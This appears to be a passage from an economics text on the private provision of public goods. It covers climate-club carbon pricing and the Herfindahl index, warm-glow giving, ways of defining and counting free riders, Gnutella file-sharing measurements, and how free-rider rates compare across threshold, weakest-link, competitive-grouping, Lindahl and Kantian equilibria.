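The formulas for equal people do not apply to countries, which differ greatly in how much they gain from a public good such as a stable climate. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows that a single number can replace n in a simple model of countries deciding how far to cut emissions.

Each ton of carbon dioxide does the same total damage wherever it comes from, and each country suffers a share of that damage equal to its share of world output. Under the Samuelson condition, the efficient carbon price equals the damage a ton does to all countries together. A country with 20% of world output that considers only itself cuts emissions as long as cutting a ton costs less than 20% of that damage, as it would under a domestic carbon price at 20% of the efficient one.

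Nordhaus calculates the world average carbon price by weighting each country's price by its share of world output. Each price is itself proportional to that share, so the average, as a fraction of the efficient price, is the sum of the squared shares. This sum is the Herfindahl index, which economists normally use to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. If three countries produce 50%, 30% and 20% of world output, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the average carbon price is 38% of the efficient price. With n equal countries the fraction is 1/n, as in the quasi-linear game, so it is 10% for ten countries.

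Using national GDPs, Nordhaus finds an index of about 12%. RICE-2010, a more detailed model with 12 regions, gives a price of 11% of the efficient level. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, uses an updated version of Nordhaus's framework in which output, emissions and damage vary by country. In the equilibrium, the United States and the European Union price carbon at 11% of the efficient level, and global emissions cuts are 7% of the efficient amount.

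Every country in this model makes some cuts, whereas in the quasi-linear game only the player who valued the good most gave anything. This is because each country's first cuts cost almost nothing and later ones cost more, so even a small country has some worth making. Because the damage per ton is constant, one country's cuts do not reduce the value of another's, so each country has a dominant strategy.

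The index gives the price as a share of the efficient price, which is not always the same as the provision ratio. In Nordhaus's simple model the two are equal because the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. He notes that the price result holds with other cost functions but the emissions result does not. If costs rose with the cube instead, the cut would be proportional to the square root of the price. Ten equal countries would still price carbon at 10% of the efficient level but would make 32% of the efficient cuts.

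### People who care about more than their own payoff

These results assume that each person counts only their own benefit. Suppose instead that Ana values each unit Ben gains as much as a fraction s of a unit for herself. Paying 10 leaves her 4 worse off and Ben 6 better off, so she pays if 6s is more than 4, or s is above two-thirds. In the four-player linear game, giving a token leaves the giver 0.6 worse off and the other three 1.2 better off in total, so s must be above one-half for a player to give. If s = 1 for everyone, each person counts the others' gains in full and the equilibrium is efficient.

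Studies of charity use the word "altruism" differently. In *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002), a pure altruist cares about how well off the charity's recipients are, not about who pays to help them. This kind of altruism does not remove free-riding, because the recipients' well-being is a public good for everyone who cares about it, and each donor would be just as happy if someone else paid.

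Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, argued that people also enjoy the act of giving, which he called warm glow. Someone who feels it does not regard another person's donation as a perfect substitute for their own. The model of pure altruism implies that a government grant to a charity, funded by taxing the donors, reduces private donations by the same amount, which economists call complete crowding out. With warm glow, donations fall by less.

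Warm glow raises contributions, but it does not by itself make them efficient. Suppose the five people with equal incomes of 34 each get an additional payoff of 0.5 ln g from their own gift of g. The equilibrium total rises from 28.3 to 70, but the efficient total also rises, from 85 to 102, because giving is now worth more. The provision ratio is therefore 69%. Provision is still too low because each giver takes their own enjoyment into account but ignores what the gift is worth to the other four.

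Andreoni tested for warm glow in his three-player, seven-token experiment by taking two tokens from every player and putting them into the public good. Self-interested players should have cut their own contributions from three tokens to one, leaving the total unchanged. Average contributions including the tax were 0.57 tokens higher than without it, so the players offset only about 71.5% of the tax. They offset 84% in the last round of each four-round game, so some of the extra giving may have come from players who expected more rounds with the same partners.

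Outside the laboratory, Ribar and Wilhelm found little sign of crowding out in donations and government grants to 125 American relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. They attribute the difference from the experiments to the number of donors. When thousands of people give, the charity already has so much money that one more dollar does little to satisfy a donor's altruism, and the enjoyment of giving is the main motive left. If so, crowding out measured in groups of three is a poor guide to crowding out at a national charity.

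### A member who would pay alone

Olson calls a group a "privileged group" if at least one member gains enough to provide some of the good alone. Such a group will not go without the good, but it can still have too little. The group in the five-person example is privileged, since the richest person would give 30 if nobody else gave anything. So is the group in the quasi-linear game, where one player pays for everything and the group has half the efficient amount.

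The group reaches the efficient amount only if the good comes as a single unit or the other members get nothing from an additional unit. If a street light costs 10 and is worth 11 to Ana, she will buy it, and one light is efficient if a second would be useless. If a second would also be worth having, the group can provide too little, as Olson's two lobbying firms did.

### Adding up, taking turns and making agreements

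The models so far also add up everyone's contributions, so one person's unit exactly replaces another's. Where the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody, as with the sea wall, some equilibria are efficient. A good that the group gets only if contributions reach a threshold can also have efficient equilibria.

Changing the timing of contributions does not help much. Varian showed that the total is typically smaller when players commit to their contributions in turn. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (Ferrari, Riedel and Steg, 2018) lets people contribute at any time, with uncertain prices and no way of taking a contribution back. When all the people are alike, a planner acting for the whole group still spends more on the good than they do in equilibrium. With payoffs like the roommates', uncertainty does not change the degree of free-riding, because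 the contributors and the planner both hesitate to spend money they cannot recover. The model excludes players who respond when someone else deviates from the expected contributions, so it does not cover the threats and rewards that are possible in repeated play.

Binding promises make more difference. Suppose Ana commits to giving Ben 5 if he pays his 10, and Ben makes the same promise to her. Paying now brings each of them 6 from the good and 5 from the other, which is more than the 10 it costs, so both pay. The promised payments cancel out, and each gains 2. Any promise between 4 and 6 works, because it covers the 4 the other person would lose by paying and is less than the 6 the promiser gains from that payment. Faias and colleagues note a general version by Varian, in which two contributors subsidise each other's giving and, with the right subsidies, reach a Lindahl equilibrium.

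Nobody can enforce such promises between countries, and any country can refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw from it. Two countries can gain by agreeing to count each other's damage, and neither gains by leaving. But in a larger coalition, each member has to set a carbon price further above the one it would choose alone, while a country that leaves still benefits from most of the others' cuts. Nordhaus calculates that only coalitions of two or three are stable when the countries are identical. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the carbon price would rise from 10% of the efficient level to 20%. Larger coalitions are stable in his model when members charge tariffs on imports from countries that stay out, which changes the payoffs and therefore the equilibrium.

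Llavador, Roemer and Stoerk (2025), in *Ratcheting up Paris*, are more optimistic. In their model, 154 countries must agree unanimously on total emissions, and they share the revenue from a global carbon price in proportion to the damage each suffers. They agree on a total that limits warming to 1.51°C. This result depends on every country accepting the unanimity rule, and the agreement breaks down if countries depart more than slightly from cooperation. The model's efficient level of warming is higher, at 1.86°C, so the countries would cut emissions by more than is efficient.

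### "Inefficient" and "too little"

The logarithmic and quasi-linear examples each have only one efficient amount, 85 and 20 respectively, however the group divides the private consumption. With most other payoffs, the efficient amount depends on that division, so there is a range of efficient amounts, and an equilibrium may provide more than some of them. Buchholz and Peters (2001), in *The overprovision anomaly of private public good supply*, say that economists had traditionally attributed this to unusual preferences. They show that when both goods are normal, such overprovision can happen only if incomes are extremely unequal.

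Buchholz and Rübbelke (2020), in *Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality*, give an example with the payoff −1/x − 1/G, for which the marginal value is x²/G². Suppose 16 people have a total income of 100. If they share it equally and pay Lindahl prices, the efficient amount is 20. If one person instead has 50 and the other 15 share the rest, the rich person gives 25 and the others give nothing, so the equilibrium provides 5 more than the efficient amount for equal incomes.

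The inequality need not be extreme in a large group. The equilibrium exceeds the equal-income efficient amount if one person has more than two-thirds of the income in a group of four, two-fifths in a group of 16 or an eighth in a group of 225. With logarithmic payoffs the equilibrium never exceeds the efficient amount, which is half the total income, because even someone with all the income would give only half of it.

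The equilibrium with 25 is still inefficient. The rich person's marginal value is 1 and the others' add up to 0.27, so the group could gain by paying for more. An amount of 20 is efficient under a different distribution of income, in which the rich person would have 6.25 instead of 50. The rich person would be far worse off, so not all 16 people would choose that outcome over the equilibrium.

Any change from the equilibrium that benefits someone and harms nobody has to include more of the good. In the five-person example, cutting the total by 1 would free 1 unit of private consumption. That isn't enough to compensate everyone, because each of the three givers would need at least 1 unit and the other two would need something as well. An equilibrium always provides too little in the sense that it has less of the good than any efficient outcome the group could move to without making someone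 worse off.

If a group cannot cooperate, concentrating income can leave everyone better off than splitting it equally. With equal incomes of 6.25, the 16 people reach an equilibrium with only 5.9 of the good and a payoff of −0.34 each. If one person has 40 and the others have 4 each, the equilibrium amount is 20, and the payoff is −0.10 for the richest person and −0.30 for each of the other 15. Those 15 are better off despite losing over a third of their income, because the richest person can now afford to provide the good alone.

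Two payoff functions can lead to the same contributions but different provision ratios. With both ln G + ln x and −1/x − 1/G, a giver keeps as much as the total amount of the good, so five people with incomes of 34 would give the same amounts in both games, for a total of 28.3. The efficient amount is 85 with the logarithmic payoffs and 52.5 with the others, which makes the provision ratios 33% and 54%. An experimenter who sets the payoffs knows which ratio is right, but someone who estimates it from actual donations has to assume how much people would value amounts of the good that they have never had.

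## Counting the free riders in an equilibrium

The five people in the example end up with 41% of the efficient amount of the good. How many of them are free-riding depends on the definition, and four plausible definitions give counts of two, two, four and five.

### Four definitions

In equilibrium the five people contribute 25, 5, 5, 0 and 0. The simplest definition counts everyone who gives nothing, which makes two free riders, the people with incomes of 20 and 10. A narrower definition counts people who give nothing while others pay for the good. That also makes two, because the other three pay. Someone who had only the list of contributions might count everyone below the average of 7, which makes four. Another definition counts everyone who gives less than an efficient share. The group reaches the efficient total of 85 if each person pays half their income, or 30, 20, 20, 10 and 5, and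 all five give less than that.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, preferred the term "easy ride" for a contribution below the right amount, because a free ride implies contributing nothing, which they did not think typical of public goods. Both terms are useful if kept distinct. A free rider values the good, gives nothing and benefits from what others give. An easy rider gives something, but less than an efficient share. A non-contributor is anyone who gives nothing, whether or not other people provide the good. The example has two free riders and three easy riders. Its free-rider rate, the number of free riders divided by the number of players, is 2/5, or 40%.

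The table shows how many people each definition counts in four outcomes.

| Outcome | Give nothing | Give nothing while others give | Give less than the average | Give less than an efficient share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-person example, equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Five-person example, everyone pays half their income | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Five people with incomes of 34, equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
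| Four-player linear game, equilibrium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The average contribution is a poor standard for identifying free riders. When everyone pays half their income, the average is 17, and the two poorest people fall below it although they are paying their full share. When five people with equal incomes each give 5.7, nobody falls below the average, although each gives only a third of the efficient share.

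The efficient share is also ambiguous, because an efficient total can be divided in many ways. Under the Lindahl division, each person pays half of their income. If the five people split the 85 equally instead, each would owe 17. The richest person's contribution of 25 would then exceed their share, and the poorest person could not pay 17 out of an income of 10. A paper that counts easy riders should therefore state which division it uses.

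### People who do not want the good, or cannot pay for it

Suppose a sixth person joins the example with an income of 50 and no use for the good. This person gives nothing, and the other five contribute the same amounts as before. Three of the six are now non-contributors, but only two are free riders, since the newcomer does not benefit from the others' contributions. The free-rider rate falls from 40% to 33% only because there are more players.

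A non-contributor who values the good only slightly still counts as a free rider, because they would be worse off without it. In the quasi-linear game, the player with a = 2 would give 2 if nobody else gave, but at the equilibrium total of 10, another unit is worth only 0.2 to them. Their unwillingness to pay for more doesn't rule them out, because no free rider in equilibrium would pay for more.

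Poor non-contributors are harder to classify. The person with an income of 10 may look too poor to give, but would give 5 if nobody else gave anything, and gives nothing because others provide 35. Someone who needs all 10 to live on would give nothing whatever the others did. Both people value the good and benefit from it, so both fit the definition of a free rider, but only the first is responding to other people's contributions. One can tell them apart in a model by working out each non-contributor's best reply when nobody else gives. This check should not replace the definition, because in the four-player linear game nobody would give even then, yet a player who keeps 20 tokens while the other three contribute 60 between them is clearly a free rider.

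A free rider can be better or worse off than the contributors, though the term also suggests someone who does well at their expense. In the linear game, the free rider earns 44 tokens and each giver earns 24. In the five-person example, everyone has 35 of the public good, but the givers each keep 35 for themselves and the free riders keep only 20 and 10. Faias and colleagues prove more generally that if people have the same preferences and differ only in income, all contributors end up equally well off and every non-contributor is worse off.

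Finally, an equilibrium can have no free riders because nobody contributes. If neither Ana nor Ben pays, neither benefits from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case as a free rider problem without free riding. In the equilibrium of the four-player linear game, nobody gives, so the good does not exist and the free-rider rate is 0%. If one player then contributes a single token by mistake, the rate jumps to 75%, while the share of non-contributors falls only from 100% to 75%. Anyone who reports a free-rider rate for a game of this kind should therefore also report the share of non-contributors.

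### The counting rule and the critical income

When the payoffs are known, the count takes four steps:

1. Solve for the equilibrium.
2. If the total contribution is zero, record no free riders and report the number of non-contributors.
3. Otherwise, list everyone who gives nothing and remove anyone who gets no benefit from the good.
4. Divide the number of people left on the list by the number of players.

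If everyone has the same payoff function, people contribute only if their income is above a critical level. With logarithmic payoffs, a giver with income w contributes w − G, so the critical income is G. In the example G is 35, so the people with incomes of 10 and 20 contribute nothing.

With other payoffs, the income cutoff for free riding is X − G, where X is the income, including what the others give, at which a person would want exactly G of the public good. In the example, people want to spend half of what they have on the public good, so they want 35 of it when they have 70, and the cutoff is 70 − 35 = 35.

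With the payoff a ln G + ln(w − g), the critical income is G/a, so it differs between people with different tastes. If the person with an income of 20 cares three times as much about the good as the others do, the equilibrium total is 36.9. The critical income is then 12.3 for that person and 36.9 for everybody else. Only the person with an income of 10 free-rides, and the free-riding rate falls to 20%.

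The critical income also depends on how rich other people are. If the richest person's income rises from 60 to 100, that person gives 50 alone and the critical income becomes 50. The two people with 40 stop giving, although their own tastes and incomes have not changed. The free-rider rate doubles to 80%, while the group gets 15 more of the good.

### How far each person falls short

A count treats a person who gives 5 out of 40 the same as a person who gives 25 out of 60. A graded measure compares each contribution with an efficient share, which here is half of income.

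| Income | Efficient share | Contribution | Shortfall | Shortfall as a percentage of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| 40 (each of two people) | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The shortfalls add up to 50, the gap between the equilibrium amount of 35 and the efficient amount of 85. The two free riders account for 15 of the 50, or 30%, and people who do give account for the other 70%.

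For a group of identical people, the graded measure reduces to one number. Cornes and Sandler divide the equilibrium contribution by the efficient one and call the result an index of easy riding, where lower values mean more easy riding. The index equals the provision ratio, so it is 33% for five people with incomes of 34. Cornes and Sandler add that it "should not be interpreted as a welfare measure".

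They also distinguish two senses in which people become free riders as a group grows. In the absolute sense, each person's contribution shrinks towards zero. In the relative sense, it shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the efficient contribution. With logarithmic payoffs and equal incomes, both happen. But suppose that each person values every unit of a good at more than its full cost, up to a total of 100 units, and places no value on any more. Splitting the cost equally is then an equilibrium, with each person contributing 10 in a group of 10 and 0.1 in a group of 1,000. Each person in the larger group gives very little but still pays their full efficient share, so a tiny contribution is not by itself evidence of free-riding.

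### Moving income between givers

Peter Warr showed in 1983 that redistributing income among the people who give to a public good does not change how much of it they provide. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended this result, known as the neutrality theorem, in *On the private provision of public goods*. Suppose the person with 60 in the example hands 4 to one of the people with 40, so that the five incomes are 10, 20, 40, 44 and 56. The three givers still have 140 between them, so G is still 140/4 = 35. The person with 56 gives 21 instead of 25 and the person with 44 gives 9 instead of 5, so both still keep 35.

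This works because a giver's choice depends on their own income plus what the others give. The others now give 4 more, so the person who lost 4 has 56 + 14 = 70 to divide, the same as the earlier 60 + 10, and chooses the same amounts of the two goods. For the same reason, the givers do not care which of them gets a pay rise. If any one of the three earns 1 more, G rises to 35.25 and each of them keeps 35.25 for themselves.

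The theorem requires that transfers be between givers and that nobody lose more than they were giving. Someone with 40 who hands 6 to the person with 60 has 34 left, which is below the critical income, so they stop giving. The total rises slightly to 35.3, and the number of free riders goes from two to three.

A neutral transfer does not change the free-rider rate, but it does change the graded measure. After the transfer of 4, the richest person's contribution falls short of half their income by 25% instead of 17%, and the recipient's falls short by 59% instead of 75%, even though all five people consume the same amounts as before.

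### Why the rate does not measure the shortfall

A group with more free riders does not necessarily have a larger shortfall. The table compares three ways of dividing a total income of 170 among five people with logarithmic payoffs. The efficient amount is 85 in each case.

| Incomes | Free-rider rate | Amount of the good | Provision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 34, 34, 34, 34 | 0% | 28.3 | 33% |
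| 10, 20, 40, 40, 60 | 40% | 35 | 41% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 166 | 80% | 83 | 98% |

The group with no free riders has the least of the good, while the group with four free riders has almost the efficient amount because one of its members owns nearly everything and spends half of it on the good.

The free-rider rate can also change when consumption does not. When five people each have an income of 34, each gives 5.7 to the public good and keeps 28.3. Suppose four of them instead hand their 5.7 to the fifth, who then has 56.7. The fifth gives 28.3 and the other four give nothing. Everyone still has 28.3 of the public good and 28.3 of private consumption, but the free-rider rate has risen from 0% to 80%.

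Concentrating income further can leave everyone better off, as it did in the group of 16 people. Faias and colleagues report a related theorem by Itaya, de Meza and Myles that equal incomes never maximise welfare in this model, and that the best distribution always leaves some people with too little income to give.

The four poor members of the most unequal group in the table are still badly off. They have 83 of the public good but only 1 each of private consumption. These payoffs rank outcomes by the product of the two, which is 83 for them, about a tenth of the 803 they would have with equal incomes. Neither the free-rider rate nor the provision ratio can replace a calculation of how well off people are.

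### Large populations and real charities

Each time someone with an income above the critical level joins the population, G and the critical income both rise. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that, as a result, the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the population grows.

In the logarithmic game, this can happen quickly. Suppose n people have incomes spread evenly between 0 and 60. The fraction with incomes above G is (60 − G)/60, and their average gift is (60 − G)/2, so in equilibrium G = n(60 − G)²/120.

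| People | Amount of the good, and critical income | Number who give | Share who give | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.1 | 13 | 13% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 59.2 | 140 | 1.4% | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9 | about 1,400 | 0.14% | 0.042 |

The number of givers rises, but a hundredfold increase in population cuts their share to about a tenth. This fall depends on incomes being spread out at the top. If ten copies of the five-person group formed one group of 50, only the ten people with incomes of 60 would give, and the share of givers would stay at 20% however many more copies joined.

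Andreoni compared this prediction with data on American charity. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, quotes him as reporting that over 85% of households gave in two national surveys. The average gift in 1971 was over $200 per household, ranging from $70 in the poorest quarter to $350 in the richest, whereas the model implies that the poorest quarter would give nothing. Andreoni concluded that the model had "little, if any, predictive power" and that a better model would need to include motives other than concern for the amount of the good, such as the warm glow he later proposed.

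Cornes and Sandler showed that people may give more when others do if contributing also gives the donor a private benefit that is worth more when there is more of the public good. Easy riding can then become less severe as a group grows.

Chung keeps Andreoni's altruists but drops the assumption that there is only one public good. In his simplest example, two people care about the same two causes, but each puts more weight on a different one and, in equilibrium, gives only to that one. The causes complement each other so closely that the outcome is efficient. Yet each person benefits from the other's cause and pays nothing towards it, so the free-rider rate is 50% for each cause and 0% for the two together. When the number of causes grows in step with the population, Chung's model has an equilibrium in which the share of people who give does not fall to zero.

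This matters for the 85% too. A household that gives to an animal shelter but not to cancer research counts as a contributor in a survey about charity in general, though it may be a free rider on cancer research. A survey can be compared with a model only if both define the good in the same way.

### What counts as zero

Solving the model by hand gives free riders a contribution of exactly zero. A numerical solver may return 0.0003 for the person with an income of 20, and simulated players who learn by trial and error may never settle at exactly zero. The usual remedy is to count any contribution below a cut-off as zero, but the cut-off has to be small compared with the gifts in the model. In the population of a million, no gift is larger than 0.085, so a cut-off of 0.1 would count everyone as a free rider. If the payoff function is known, it is safer to compare each person's income with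 the critical income, which separates small givers from free riders without a cut-off.

Records of real behaviour don't include payoff functions. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) logged 24 hours of messages on a network whose users' computers sent one another music and other files without a central server. Almost 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all answers to searches.

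The raw count was 22,084 out of 33,335 peers, or 66%. The higher figure allows for downloads that would fail because of the way some peers connected to the internet. If peers sharing ten files or fewer also count as free riders, the 66% rises to 73%. It rises much further if contributing means sharing files that somebody wants. About 63% of the peers that shared files never appeared in the log answering a search, so by this standard nearly nine peers in ten contributed nothing. That is probably too high, since the log captured only some of the answers.

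All these figures count non-contributors, who may include peers that shared nothing but also downloaded nothing, and so were not free riders. Adar and Huberman could not measure how much each peer downloaded because Gnutella hid which peer had sent a search.

Estimates of the proportion of Gnutella users who shared no files differ sharply. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, put it at nearly 85% and reported that the network's performance was getting worse. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, put it at 15%. The higher figure still appears in later work, such as *Peer-to-Peer Network* by Mane and Ratnaparkhi (2023).

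Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that requested a list of shared files from every peer it could find. On 13 June 2005 it found 2.2 million peers but reached only 410,512, largely because firewalls blocked the rest or the peers had already left. The estimate that 15% of peers in the whole network offered no files assumes that the peers the program could not reach behaved like the ones it could. Without that assumption, the share could have been anywhere between 3% and 85%. Another 4% of peers hid their lists. Zhao and colleagues classed these separately, and counting them as free riders would raise the estimate to 19%.

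They concluded that free-riding on Gnutella had fallen from 66% in 2000 to 25% in a 2002 study and 15% in 2005, and suggested that this was because of faster connections and encouragement from software companies. But the 2000 figure came from messages in which peers announced how many files they shared, while the 2005 figure came from peers that accepted a direct connection, so the change in method may explain some of the fall.

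## Choosing which equilibria to compare

The 40% free-rider rate in the five-person example is for the Nash equilibrium of a game played once. A paper on free-rider rates in different equilibria might compare two Nash equilibria of the same game, if the game has more than one. Another might compare the Nash equilibrium with the result of a different solution concept, which is a rule for picking out some outcomes of a game as stable or reasonable. A third might compare a game played once with the same game played repeatedly.

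Comparisons of free-riding rates support different conclusions depending on what is compared. Two Nash equilibria of one game have the same players, incomes and payoff functions, so any difference in their rates comes from what the players expect of one another. Comparing two solution concepts shows how much the predicted free-riding depends on assumptions about how people reason. One-shot and repeated play are different games, so an experimenter can randomly assign groups to one or the other, but not to one of two equilibria of the same game, because the players' own choices determine which one they reach.

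### Threshold goods

The five-person example and the linear game each have only one Nash equilibrium, so comparing Nash equilibria requires a different game. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) studies a game in which each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and the group gets the good only if enough players contribute. Suppose there are five players, a contribution costs 10, and the good is worth 30 to each player if at least three contribute. Contributions are not refunded if fewer than three do.

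Nobody giving is an equilibrium, because a single contributor would lose 10 and get nothing. Exactly three players giving is also an equilibrium, because a giver who dropped out would save 10 but lose 30, and either of the other two players would pay 10 for a good they already have. There are ten such equilibria, one for each way of choosing three givers from five. No other fixed number of givers is an equilibrium, because with one, two, four or five, at least one giver's contribution makes no difference and that player would rather keep the 10.

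There are also mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random. Suppose each player gives with probability q. A player's contribution matters only if exactly two of the other four give, which happens with probability 6q²(1−q)². Players choose at random only if giving and not giving have the same average payoff, so 30 times this probability must equal the cost of 10. The equation 6q²(1−q)² = 1/3 has two solutions, about 0.62 and 0.38.

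| Equilibrium | Chance of getting the good | Players who give nothing | Free-rider rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Exactly three give | 100% | 40% | 40% | 24 |
| Each gives with probability 0.62 | 72% | 38% | 19% | 15.3 |
| Each gives with probability 0.38 | 28% | 62% | 10% | 4.7 |

The free-rider rates for the mixed equilibria are averages over many plays. They are lower than the shares of players who give nothing, because a player who gives nothing benefits only when at least three others give.

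The equilibrium with the highest free-rider rate is the best one for the group. Three players give and two free ride, which does no harm because a fourth contribution would add nothing. When each player instead gives with probability 0.62, the five pay about 31 in total on average, slightly more than the 30 that three givers would pay, but they get the good only 72% of the time. The best equilibrium's free-rider rate of 40% also matches the rate in the five-person example, where the group gets only 41% of the efficient amount.

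Groups are more likely to reach some of these equilibria than others. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, note that the mixed equilibrium with less giving is unstable when players gradually switch to whichever choice has the higher payoff. If players give slightly more often than 38% of the time, a contribution is more likely to be decisive, so giving has the higher payoff and becomes more common still. If they give slightly less often, giving declines until nobody gives. At 62%, a small rise in giving makes a contribution less likely to be decisive, which pushes the probability of giving back down. Experiments are therefore unlikely to find many groups at 38%.

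Nöldeke and Peña also prove that in the better mixed equilibrium, both the average payoff and the chance of getting the good fall as the group grows. In this example, adding a sixth player lowers the chance from 72% to 58%. With seven players the equation has no solution, so the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike is one where nobody gives. Three of the seven could still contribute while the other four free-ride, but the group would need some way to decide which three.

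Small changes in the rules can change the list of equilibria. If players get their money back when the group misses the threshold, a lone contributor loses nothing, so one player giving becomes an equilibrium. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that a refund keeps every equilibrium in which players do not randomise, and may add others. The refund also raises the expected number of givers in the mixed equilibria. In the example, the probability of giving rises to two-thirds, and the group gets the good 79% of the time.

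McBride (2003) found that uncertainty about the threshold can raise or lower contributions, depending on the value of the good. Suppose the number of contributions needed is equally likely to be two, three or four. If the good is worth 60 to each player, a fourth contribution has a one-in-three chance of mattering, which is worth 20, so four players give instead of three. If the good is worth 15, that chance is worth only 5, and nobody gives.

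The number of contributions needed also determines the free-rider rate in the efficient equilibrium. Bolle and Spiller place threshold games between the volunteer's dilemma, in which one contribution is enough, and the stag hunt, in which everyone must contribute. With five players, the efficient equilibrium has a free-rider rate of 80% in the volunteer's dilemma, 40% when three must contribute and 0% in the stag hunt. Two groups that cooperate equally well can therefore have different free-rider rates because their games require different numbers of contributors.

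### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three ways contributions can combine, using a city's defences as an illustration. The strength of a single wall may depend on everyone's total work. If the wall varies in height, whether it holds depends on its lowest section, which makes defence a weakest-link good. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, defence is a best-shot good.

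The quasi-linear game with three players who value the good at a = 10, 8 and 2 had a single equilibrium when contributions added up, and two of the three players were free riders. If the smallest contribution sets the amount instead, nobody gains by giving more than the others, and each player wants to match the others' contribution up to their own a, so any equal contribution from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium. The free-rider rate is 0% in all of them, because a player who gives nothing leaves everyone, including themselves, without the good.

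Even the best of these equilibria is inefficient, because it provides 2 of the good and the group would do best if each player gave 6.7. The player with a = 2 would have to be compensated for giving that much. If all three players had a = 10, the best equilibrium would be efficient. Varian points out that everyone prefers the largest equilibrium, so it seems the natural one to expect. He also points out that two players who contribute in turn will reach it. When the amount of the good is the sum of the contributions, taking turns tends to reduce the total.

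For the best-shot good, Varian says that the player who values the good most pays for it alone, as when contributions add up. That is one equilibrium, in which the player with a = 10 gives 10. In another, the player with a = 8 gives 8 and the other two give nothing. The player with a = 10 cannot top up the 8 with an extra 2 and would have to pay the full 10 for a higher wall. Giving nothing is worth 20.8 to that player and paying is worth 13.0, so the player gives nothing.

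The free-rider rate is 67% in both equilibria, although the amounts differ. It is also 67% at the efficient outcome, where one player provides 20 and the others provide nothing, because a second, lower wall would be a waste. The group might share the cost through side payments, but only one contribution would count. For a best-shot good, a high free-rider rate is therefore not evidence of under-provision.

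### Competitive grouping

In the linear game, nobody gives because a player's contribution has no effect on what the others do. Competitive grouping changes this by making each player's group depend on how much that player gives. Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues, in *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping*, gave 12 players 100 tokens each. After the players chose their contributions, a computer ranked the players by amount given and put the top four in one group, the next four in another and the last four in a third, breaking ties at random. Each group shared the returns on its own contributions as in the linear game, with a marginal per-capita return of 0.5 in some sessions and 0.3 in others.

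Nobody giving is still an equilibrium, but everybody giving 100 is not. At a return of 0.5, each player would then earn 200, but a player who gave nothing would be placed in the bottom group with three full contributors and earn 100 + 150 = 250. The game has another equilibrium, in which most players give everything and a few give nothing.

At a return of 0.5, that equilibrium has ten full contributors and two players who give nothing. Everyone in the top two groups contributes and earns 200. In the bottom group, the two contributors earn 100 each and the two non-contributors earn 200 each. Ties are broken at random, so each contributor has a one-in-five chance of ending up in the bottom group and earns 180 on average. Nobody gains by switching, because a contributor who gave nothing would share the bottom group with only one contributor and earn 150, and a non-contributor who gave everything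 would earn about 186 on average instead of 200.

At a return of 0.3, the equilibrium has three non-contributors. The free-rider rates are therefore 17% and 25%, compared with 0% when nobody gives. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues prove that a nearly efficient equilibrium of this kind exists if the return is high enough, at least 0.273 for 12 players in groups of four. The number of non-contributors is always smaller than the group size.

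Over 80 rounds, players contributed an average of 83.8 tokens at the higher return and 70.1 at the lower return, close to the equilibrium predictions of 83.3 and 75. But only 7.1% of choices at the higher return and 10.9% at the lower return were exactly zero, less than half the predicted shares, because some players gave intermediate amounts or close to zero. Individual players also switched back and forth between giving everything and giving nothing. A close match in average contributions is therefore not enough to confirm an equilibrium's free-rider rate.

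### Lindahl and Kantian equilibrium

The five-person example has only one Nash equilibrium, but other solution concepts give different outcomes for the same game. In the Lindahl equilibrium, for example, each person pays their own fixed share of the cost, and the shares are set so that everyone wants the same amount of the good. With logarithmic payoffs, people spend half their income on the good whatever their share is, so the five people pay for 85 units and nobody free-rides.

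*Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2026) traces the modern definition of Lindahl equilibrium to the economist Foley, who named it after Lindahl in 1970. Foley proved that the outcome lies in the core, meaning that no group could take its own money and spend it in a way that all its members preferred. If the three richest people in the example broke away and each still paid half their income, they would have 70 of the good instead of 85.

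The economist John Roemer reached the same outcome in a different way. *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer 2010) defines a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium as one in which no player would like everyone's contributions to change in the same proportion. A Nash player considers changing only their own contribution, while a Kantian player considers everyone making the same change. Roemer named the equilibrium after Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

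We solve the example by multiplying all five contributions by r. A person who gives g then gets a payoff of ln(rG) + ln(w − rg). Its slope at r = 1 is 1 − g/(w − g), which is zero when g = w/2, so everyone gives half their income, the total is 85 and nobody free-rides.

*Kant and Lindahl* (Roemer and Silvestre, 2023) shows that this agreement with Lindahl's approach holds generally. If all contributions rise or fall in the same proportion, each person always pays the same fraction of the total, as they would with a fixed share of the cost. Both concepts therefore give each person the same problem to solve.

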